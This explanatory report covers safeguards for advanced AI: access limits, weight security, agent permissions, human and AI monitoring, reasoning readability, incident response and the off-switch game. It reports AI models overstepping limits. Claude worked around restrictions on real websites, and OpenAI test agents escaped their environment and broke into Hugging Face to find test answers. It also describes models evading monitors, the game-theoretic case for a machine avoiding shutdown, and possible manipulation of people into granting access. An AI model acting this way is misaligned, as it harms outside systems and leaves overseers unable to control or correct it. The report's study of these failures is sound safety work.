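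Similar schemes exist for biology. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals a version of its models with looser biology filters. OpenAI concedes that its ordinary safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. The virologist's institute might qualify, but a retired virologist working from home would not.

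### The limited release of Claude Mythos

When filters are not good enough for a public release, a developer can limit access to a chosen group. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project.

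The aim was to let defenders fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic had privately warned officials that Mythos made large cyberattacks significantly more likely that year, according to an Axios report that Fortune (2026) cited.

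Anthropic widened access in steps. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The same month, the company released Fable 5 to the public with its filters, while Mythos 5 stayed with a small group. In August it let business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code, as announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The October scheme let individual defenders apply, and they can now get Mythos 5.2.

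A limited release protects only to the extent that those given access keep others out. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research* included a headline saying that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. Feedbagel is a news aggregator and gives little detail, but a leak would not be surprising with dozens of organisations involved.

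The head start is also temporary. Anthropic wrote that it "will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", and OpenAI soon offered its own GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. Even a delay of a few months helps a lot in computer security, because a repaired flaw stays repaired once people install the update. Organisations outside the group had to wait for their suppliers' repairs and could not use the model to check software they had written themselves, so a small hospital with old custom software gained less than a large bank. A delay helps less in biology, which has no equivalent of a software update that protects everyone within weeks.

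### Guarding the weights

All of these measures assume that people reach the model through its developer, so they fail if someone steals the weights.

Developers limit how many employees can access the weights, require a second person's approval, and watch for unusual copying. They can also cap how fast data leaves the machines that store the weights. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. At 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy it, which gives the security team time to notice.

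These precautions are hardly noticeable to ordinary users, but they slow the developer's researchers, who have to wait for approvals and cannot move a model freely between machines. Security strong enough to stop a well-funded state would slow researchers much more, which helps explain why developers adopt it late.

Theft of a model can go unnoticed for a long time because the original stays in place. The developer may find out only when a copy appears online or investigators recognise that the model was used in an attack. The developer cannot then update the stolen copy or ban people from using it.

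### How much the layers add up to

Developers rely on several layers because each of them leaks. Suppose that three layers each miss 10% of attempts at misuse. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If three layers of safeguards each stop 90% of misuse attempts and fail independently, 10 out of 10,000 attempts would succeed. But if the same attempts defeat every layer, the second and third layers add nothing, and 1,000 would succeed.

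In practice, the layers' failures partly overlap, and even a partial overlap lets many more attempts through. Suppose that 5% of attempts use a cover story good enough to defeat all three layers, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. If each layer still misses 10% of attempts overall, about 5% get through all three, which is 50 times as many as if the layers were fully independent.

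Refusal training, filters and account monitoring are likely to share weaknesses because all three depend on what the user writes. An identity check uses different evidence, such as a passport or a company register, so a convincing cover story in a conversation does not help a user pass it. A developer may therefore gain more protection from a mediocre safeguard of a different kind than from a second excellent filter.

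### Limiting what an agent can do

The layers described so far deal mainly with harmful requests. An agent can also do damage while carrying out a legitimate request, so the business that runs it needs to set its own limits on the agent. In the Playbook, Stix and colleagues recommend three measures that work even though researchers cannot yet reliably determine what a model can do or is inclined to do.

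An agent's deployment context is its purpose and the setting where it works. Stix and colleagues advise a business to decide whether that context is high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, military work or AI research, and to trace how a failure could spread to connected systems. A retailer's website is not critical infrastructure, but if its servers also send orders to a pharmacy chain, a failure could leave patients without medicine.

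Affordances are the resources and opportunities the agent has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or a link to the backup store. The retailer should ask what harm each one would make possible and whether the agent needs it. An agent that restarts servers, for example, does not need email.

Permissions are the authorisations that determine how the agent may use its affordances. A link to the backup store is an affordance, and the right to delete from it is a permission. Stix and colleagues apply the principle of least privilege, an old rule of computer security that gives a user or program only the access its task requires. For the retailer's agent, this could mean:

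| Task | What the agent may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Add machines when traffic rises | Start standard machines up to a daily spending limit | Raise the limit or open new accounts |
| Install updates | Use an approved list, on a few machines at a time | Install software from anywhere else |
| Remove old files | Move them to a holding area for 30 days | Delete them permanently or change the backups |
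| Restart crashed machines | Restart them and read the error messages | Read customer records or change its own permissions and logs |

Under these rules, an agent that misjudged which files the retailer needed would move them to the holding area, and the engineer could put them back in the morning. A thief who took over the agent would get no customer records from it. The retailer pays for a month of extra storage, and on an unusually busy night the shop may slow down until somebody raises the spending limit. The retailer could also require a person to approve some actions, but that helps only if the person has time to judge them.

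Permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that can read customer records and also post to a public website can publish the records, so the retailer has to check what the permissions allow in combination. Permissions also tend to grow. After an outage, an engineer may give the agent wider access to fix the problem and forget to take it back. Stix and colleagues warn that highly advanced systems might manipulate people into granting more access.

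A sudden rise in refused actions in the agent's log can be an early sign of trouble. The limits may no longer suit the job, or the agent may be trying to do something outside it. Excess permissions don't cause refusals, so they can go unnoticed until the agent misuses them.

### Open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which removes most of these layers. Users can train the refusals away and leave out the filters. They need no account, so the developer cannot monitor or check them. The developer also cannot withdraw the model after finding a dangerous ability.

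A few protections remain for open models. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, although someone who has that material can train the model on it later, and leaving it out may make the model less useful for vaccine research. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can still screen orders. A business that runs an open model as an agent can restrict its permissions as it would with any other model.

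The first argument for openness is that it gives users more control. The retailer can retrain a model it holds, keep its customers' data on its own machines and keep working if the developer changes its terms. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every user after a White House directive, which frustrated security and technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Anthropic could not have disabled a model that customers already had on their own servers.

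Openness also helps safety researchers, who often need to examine or retrain a model. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, worked on small open models. Openness spreads power too, which matters to anyone worried about a few companies deciding who may use the best systems. Park (2026) argued that Anthropic was presenting its closed safeguards as a commercial advantage ahead of its share offering. A company can sincerely believe in its safeguards and still profit from an argument against its open competitors.

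These benefits are good reasons to publish most models, which are not capable enough to contribute to a catastrophe. They are weaker reasons to publish a model that has crossed a weapons threshold, because one serious misuse could outweigh them and publication cannot be undone. As defenders of openness can point out, keeping one model closed often achieves little if a similar one is already public, but this has to be checked against the models available at the time, including smaller specialised ones. Park noted that on the day Anthropic relaxed its biology filter, scientists from Stanford and the Arc Institute published evidence that their Evo models could design working virus genomes. Those viruses infect bacteria, and the weights of the Evo models are public. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes restricting access to specialised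 tools of this kind too.

As a partial compromise, a developer can keep a model closed while defenders use it to repair software, then publish the weights once the repairs are in place. This works better in computer security than in biology, for the same reason that limited release does.

### Internal use

A developer's own staff use its newest models before anyone else. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for weeks to search for software flaws before announcing the model in April 2026. A rule that applies when a company releases a model does not cover this period of internal use, and it never applies to a model the company keeps for itself.

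Several safeguards are also weaker inside the company. Capability testers, for example, work with model versions that rarely refuse requests and have no filters. Agents that help with AI research may be able to change the code that trains the next model, so a mistake or sabotage could carry over into later systems. Stix and colleagues count AI research as a high-stakes context for that reason.

Developers have some grounds for lighter rules when they use their own models internally. They know who their employees are, can monitor every machine and can switch a model off without breaking a contract. These advantages help mainly against misuse by outsiders, and less against an agent that exceeds its task or a chief executive who wants a powerful model for himself.

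In October 2026, Anthropic reported on its *Alignment* page that it had investigated unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use. Claude had acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In the Playbook's terms, this access was an affordance that the tests had been given too freely.

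The same restrictions could apply to everyday internal work. A developer could let a research agent write training code but not run it on the largest machines. The agent would not need access to the weights of unreleased models or to the records of its own activity. These limits would slow the developer's fastest-moving teams, whose managers would also decide whether to accept them. Customers can complain or go elsewhere if a limit is excessive, and they can go to the press if a missing limit harms them. But when a limit is missing inside the company, outsiders usually find out only if the company tells them or the model's actions reach someone else's systems.

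## Keeping people able to supervise AI at work

A business can't control everything an agent does by limiting its permissions, so it also needs people to supervise the agent at work. A supervisor can approve each action before it happens (human in the loop), watch the agent with the power to step in (on the loop), or review its actions afterwards (after the loop). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and checks overall results. It also points out that such arrangements suit systems that give a person one output at a time, such as a credit score, but an agent may take hundreds of actions towards a single result.

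### Matching the supervision to the risk

The right form of supervision depends mostly on how fast an action can do harm, how severe the harm would be and whether anyone could undo it. Manheim and Homewood compare the time until harm occurs with the time a person needs to understand the problem and react. If the harm comes first, even an attentive observer can't prevent it.

| Form | Where it suits | How it fails |
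|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Rare actions that can wait and would do severe or permanent damage, such as deleting backups | Requests come so often that people stop reading them |
| Watching and stepping in | Harm that builds up visibly over minutes or hours, such as runaway spending | The harm outpaces the person, or attention lapses |
| Reviewing afterwards | Frequent actions with small, reversible effects, such as moving old files to a holding area | Nobody notices the error, or it is too late to reverse it |

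Many workplaces combine these forms. Banks stop some fraudulent payments as they happen and reverse others later. A hospital's infusion pump has fixed dose limits, and staff also monitor it.

When an agent's actions are too fast to approve and too damaging to reverse, the business has to set strict limits in advance or do without the agent. Manheim and Homewood also see little value in watching an AI system change complex software, because even the people who maintain the software often can't foresee what a change will do. Automatic tests are more useful in that case. Supervision that works can also stop working when people use the system differently. Their example is a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain, which becomes unsafe once parents use it to send their children to school alone.

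### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI that screens job applicants and AI in medical devices. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must make it possible for the people in charge to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
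- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The last requirement would help the retailer's engineer, whose agent could do damage if it stopped halfway through moving files. A stricter rule applies to identifying people remotely from biometric data, for example by facial recognition. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless this is considered disproportionate under the law for police, migration or border work.

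Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The retailer's server agent is probably not a high-risk system, so any similar measures the retailer adopted would be voluntary.

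*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act's rule on automation bias for focusing on developers and not adequately covering system design and working conditions as causes of the bias. A developer can warn reviewers about over-reliance, for example, but only their employer can give them more time. Engineers also need more detailed guidance than the rule provides. The relevant European standard was still in development in December 2025, according to the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish AI regulator.

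### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a test that doesn't depend on the legal category. They argue that a supervisor is effective only with all four of the following:

- causal power, meaning the ability to change the outcome;
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and choose a response;
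- self-control, meaning the ability to stay attentive, make a decision and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, meaning a genuine wish to reduce the risk.

How much of each a supervisor needs depends on the stakes, but a serious lack of any one can make the others useless. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), notes that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

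The conditions can serve as a checklist for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked users to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives data on how users responded to these requests.

| Condition | Did users have it? |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Yes. They could refuse a command before it ran. |
| Epistemic access | Partly. They saw the command but might not know everything it would affect. |
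| Self-control | Less as a session went on. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. |
| Fitting intentions | Mixed. They wanted to avoid damage, but they also wanted to finish the job, and checking slowed them down. |

The figures on self-control come from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never have run. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

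In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. A careful user might approve just as many, since most commands are safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do use their judgement on larger decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention that repeated requests cause. Some users avoid the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks off.

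Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The testers also had no project of their own at risk, and might have read more carefully if they had.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Studies of doctors have measured automation bias in experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

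Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose advice had no added errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

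Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI advice. The experts generally did better with the advice, but the study also found a 7% rate of automation bias, defined as wrong advice overturning an estimate that had been correct. Time pressure didn't make these cases more frequent, but it made the errors larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

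The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra work or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

Some evidence suggests that people with a stake in the result are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where an analysis could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This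 suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot, although it doesn't show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

People can also rely on a machine too little. Judges in Kentucky at first followed a tool that estimated defendants' risk, then gradually returned to their old habits, according to a 2018 study that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites.

Employers can improve these results. Sterz and colleagues suggest giving reviewers practice with deliberate errors and having them judge a case before they see the machine's answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a different method on 72 doctors, again with deliberate errors in half the cases. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and score based on ratings by three other AI models. That group scored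 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't see this information (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the method made doctors partly dependent on the models that produced the ratings.

Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He concluded that the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for harm. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm and present evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then to get the plan approved through a democratic public review.

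The medical studies support Green's demand for evidence more clearly than they support a general conclusion that oversight fails. Pathologists did better overall with AI advice, and the results varied with experience, effort and time. A business could test its own reviewers in a similar way by adding harmless mock errors to their usual cases, then change the job if they miss too many.

### How many people it takes

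Even excellent reviewers can't keep up with a large number of agents. Suppose that a company runs 1,000 agents, each takes 60 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to review an action:

1,000 × 60 = 60,000 actions an hour

60,000 ÷ 120 reviews per person per hour = 500 people

The company needs 500 people on duty at any moment, even if no one takes breaks. To cover all 168 hours of the week with people who work 40, it would have to employ 2,100. If an automatic filter sends only 1% of actions to people, five reviewers can handle the remaining 600 an hour. But the filter sends them the unusual cases, which take longer to understand. At five minutes each, reviewing 600 actions an hour would take 50 people.

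The results then depend heavily on the filter, because reviewers never see the harmful actions it misses. Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure of supervision that multiplies coverage, detection and remediation. Applied here, it multiplies the share of harmful actions that the filter flags, the share of those that reviewers recognise, and the share of those that they can still prevent or undo. All the numbers in this table are invented, except that the second row uses the testers' 13.6%:

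| Filter flags | Reviewers recognise | Reviewers can prevent or undo | Harmful actions dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 75% | 54% |
| 90% | 13.6% | 75% | 9% |
| 50% | 80% | 75% | 30% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

If the filter misses half of the harmful actions, even perfect reviewers can catch only the other half. The company can estimate how many the filter misses by having people check a random sample of unflagged actions. Checking one in a thousand would mean reviewing about 60 actions an hour, which would take half of one person's time. Very rare harms would still take a long time to appear in the sample.

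### Using AI to monitor AI

A fixed rule can flag every deletion, but judging whether a particular deletion fits the task requires reading the user's instructions and what the agent has done so far. Developers therefore use AI monitors, which can read every action without getting tired.

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code users. In this mode, an AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that appear irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

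The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline in long sessions. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943. If the testers' refusals had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, so the two checks seem to have shared some weaknesses.

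Results from real use also favoured the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These results are less conclusive because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

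Monitors also make mistakes. Apollo Research tested the classifier on synthetic attacks designed to find its weaknesses. It missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. A monitor built from the same model as the agent may misunderstand the same situations the agent does. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to checking each action when the work affects other teams, which saves his attention for decisions where a mistake would harm others.

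### Whether a model's reasoning stays readable

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of an action's purpose. When the retailer's agent moves forty files, for example, its reasoning might mention a full disk or a plan to remove inconvenient files. With that information, the monitor could raise an alarm before the deletion instead of after it.

Written reasoning can help human reviewers too. In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), doctors were most accurate when the model explained its advice step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it gave a list of possible diagnoses, even though doctors are familiar with that format.

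All of this helps only if the reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models often failed to mention a hint that had influenced their answers. That December, OpenAI researchers found that monitors detected misbehaviour much better with access to the reasoning than with only actions and answers. The OpenAI researchers also saw no large loss in the readability of the reasoning from training at the scale then in use.

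That advantage may not last. In the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak and colleagues from several leading developers and institutes called it fragile. Training can reward reasoning that looks good whether or not it is informative, and future models may do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read. OpenAI also found in 2026 that Astra could sometimes evade monitors in tests that instructed it to, which is another reason not to rely on reasoning alone. Developers can measure readability again for each new model and have monitors compare the reasoning with the model's actions.

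### Whether oversight mainly shifts the blame

Critics say a company can use a reviewer to take the blame for a system the reviewer can't really control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. Tech Policy Press's *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* argues that companies can avoid the EU's limits on fully automated decisions by setting up a review department, and that this moves the burden to people with little power.

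In 2017, the police force in Durham, in the north of England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool. An officer could therefore be formally responsible for a decision that the software had largely shaped.

Defenders of oversight can answer with the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues hold that a supervisor is morally responsible only with causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so a reviewer who lacks any of these is a poor target for blame. Several people can also share responsibility, so appointing a reviewer doesn't excuse the company. People who do such work seem to judge themselves similarly. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw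 a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash than participants who had one.

Defenders also point to cases where people caught automated systems' errors. If a system wrongly refuses someone a job or benefit, a capable reviewer gives them a person to appeal to. Removing the reviewer would take away that protection without making the company more accountable.

These are good arguments for giving reviewers real power, but they don't prevent a company from blaming a reviewer who has none. An investigator can check who set the workload, what information the reviewer had and whether she could slow the agents down without being punished. Reporting rules matter too, because people who must justify every override may stop overriding, as Sterz and colleagues warn. If the retailer's engineer has to write a report whenever she stops the agent, but never when she lets it continue, approving is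 safer for her career.

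## Detecting failures, stopping the system and recovering

Some failures get past every supervisor, and a system may do damage for hours or weeks before anyone notices. An organisation that runs AI systems therefore needs an incident response plan that sets out how people will find a failure, limit it, repair the damage and decide whether to start the system again. Companies have long had such plans for computer break-ins, but an AI agent that goes wrong is a different problem because the company started it and may depend on it.

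### From the alarm to the restart

Suppose an alarm alerts the retailer's engineer at 2 a.m. that the server agent is deleting customers' orders. The response has seven steps, and someone must have the authority to take each one.

| Step | What the retailer does | Who needs authority |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Confirms that orders are disappearing | Anyone who notices must be able to raise an alarm |
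| Contain | Withdraws the agent's right to delete and cuts its link to the backups | The engineer on duty |
| Stop | Halts every copy of the agent | The engineer on duty |
| Preserve evidence | Saves the logs, the agent's instructions and copies of the affected machines | Security staff, who can forbid anyone to wipe a machine |
| Notify | Tells customers, the model's developer and any regulator | A named manager with legal advice |
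| Find the cause | Works out why the agent deleted orders and why nobody noticed sooner | Investigators from outside the agent's team |
| Decide on restart | Checks the repairs against written conditions | A senior manager whose targets don't depend on the agent |

The engineer must be able to stop the agent without waking a manager, because a needless stop usually costs much less than a late one. If a night without the agent costs $2,000 and losing the orders would cost $1 million (both figures are invented), stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real failure exceeds 0.2%. A restart can normally wait, and somebody other than the people who run the agent should decide when it happens, because they have the strongest reasons to rush it.

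The steps of responding to an incident can conflict. Switching off a machine may erase memory that investigators need, so it is sometimes better to disconnect it from the network first. Rebuilding the servers restores service but destroys evidence of what happened. The company can't wait for a full explanation before notifying people outside it, because they may need to change passwords and the law may set a deadline.

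Recovery often includes a rollback, or return to an earlier state that worked. The retailer can restore orders from a backup, and a developer can put an older version of a model back into service. A rollback works better the sooner someone notices the failure. If the retailer keeps seven daily backups and the agent has been corrupting orders for eleven days, every backup contains some of the damage. A rollback also can't undo a disclosure, such as an email or a secret that outsiders have read.

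### Stopping a system that has spread

Stopping a model is simplest when the developer runs every copy on machines it controls. In June, after a US order concerning foreign nationals' access, Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide the same day. The Bridge Chronicle's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Tools* (2026) reported that the order raised questions about how far businesses can rely on AI that another company hosts.

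If a hospital uses a hosted model to schedule operations, stopping the model suddenly can harm patients. Managers who know this will hesitate to stop the model even when they should. The hospital can prepare by keeping an older system or a paper procedure and practising with it. It can also ask for a partial stop, in which the model still reads the schedule but can't change it.

A developer keeps saved versions of a model from several stages of training, and may have trained other models from it. Responders can't shut down a version they don't know about, so the developer needs a complete list of these models before anything goes wrong. An agent may also have stored files or used accounts on other companies' services, in which case the developer needs those companies' help to clean up.

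If someone has published or stolen the weights, nobody can stop every copy. Defenders can only protect the likely targets, for example by repairing software flaws and closing accounts. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. Such an order would work only on copies that the developer can still reach.

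### How a stop command fails

Safety engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find weaknesses in a stop procedure before anyone needs it. The method comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and treats accidents as failures of control, even when no part has broken. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapted it to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They stress that an AI system can operate exactly as its developer trained it and still create a hazard.

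Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as the loss of customer records, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as an agent that deletes files while nobody can intervene. They then draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. After that they look for ways in which each command could be unsafe, and finally for the causes. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and John Thomas (2018) lists four types of unsafe command, which for the retailer's stop button look like this:

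| Failure | Result | Possible cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent keeps deleting orders | The engineer mistakes the alarm for routine maintenance, or fears blame for a false alarm | A rule to stop unless she can rule out a failure |
| Given wrongly | The agent halts halfway through moving files, or the wrong agent halts | Her screen doesn't show what each agent is doing | A stop that first completes or reverses the current step |
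| Given too late | The orders have gone | The alarm came late, or a manager had to approve | An automatic block on irreversible actions |
| Ended too soon | The agent restarts and deletes more orders | Staff repaired the damage without finding the cause | Written conditions for a restart |

STPA also covers a correct command that has no effect, perhaps because it reaches only some of the machines. The engineer therefore needs confirmation from the servers. If the confirmation comes from the agent instead, she may think the stop worked when it didn't.

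The method gives no probabilities, and a mistake in the control structure diagram can cause analysts to miss a whole set of failures. Barrett and colleagues worked through only a simple control structure. They left groups of agents, and systems that alter their own training, for later work, and they consider it an open question whether the method can be used on AI far more capable than today's.

### The off-switch game

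An agent that pursues a goal may have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell worked out when a machine would do better to leave its off switch enabled.

The machine in their game has a possible action and three options. It can act, switch itself off, or defer to a person, who either allows the action or switches the machine off. The machine's payoff is whatever the action is worth to the person, but only she knows that value. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

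Acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switching off: 0

Deferring to a perfect judge: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the person stops the action only when it would do harm. It yields 4 more than acting only because the machine is uncertain. If the machine were certain that the action was good, acting and deferring would both yield 10.

Real people make mistakes. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields:

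0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This equals 2 when e is 0.4. If the person errs more often than that, the machine does better by acting without her. With these payoffs, a machine that favours acting should defer only while the person's error rate is below its own chance of being wrong. The more confident it is, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate:

| Machine's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which acting is better |
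|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Whether this machine should defer to a person also depends on the type of mistake she makes. A person who never blocks a good action is worth deferring to even if she misses most bad ones, because each stop she makes prevents a loss. Only wrongful stops give the machine a reason to avoid her. It would therefore put up little resistance to a reviewer who approves almost everything, even though she would prevent little harm.

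The model assumes that the machine's only aim is to give the person what she wants and that its probabilities are right. It also assumes that she understands the action and that waiting for her has no downside. Developers don't currently know how to guarantee that the first assumption holds.

Critics have also challenged the other assumptions. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey showed that a machine can lose its reason to obey if its designer makes a mistake in specifying its beliefs about human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that a machine that has learned everything it can from people no longer gains by asking them, even if what it learned is wrong. He called this the problem of fully updated deference. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Andrew Garber and colleagues modelled a machine with information that the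 person lacked, and found that its best strategy sometimes included avoiding the off switch, even when the person reasoned perfectly.

Russell concludes from the game that builders should keep machines uncertain about what people want. That is sensible advice for future systems, but it does little to help the retailer's engineer with the agent she has. She can't inspect its uncertainty, so she needs a switch that the agent has no permission to alter.

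### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The largest publicly known test of an AI developer's incident response came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. Agents running on the two models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers.

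The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and similar credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from a single weekend. In an update to its public notice, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

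| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alarm leads staff to a hacking test, and they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
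| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 July | Another alarm goes off at OpenAI |
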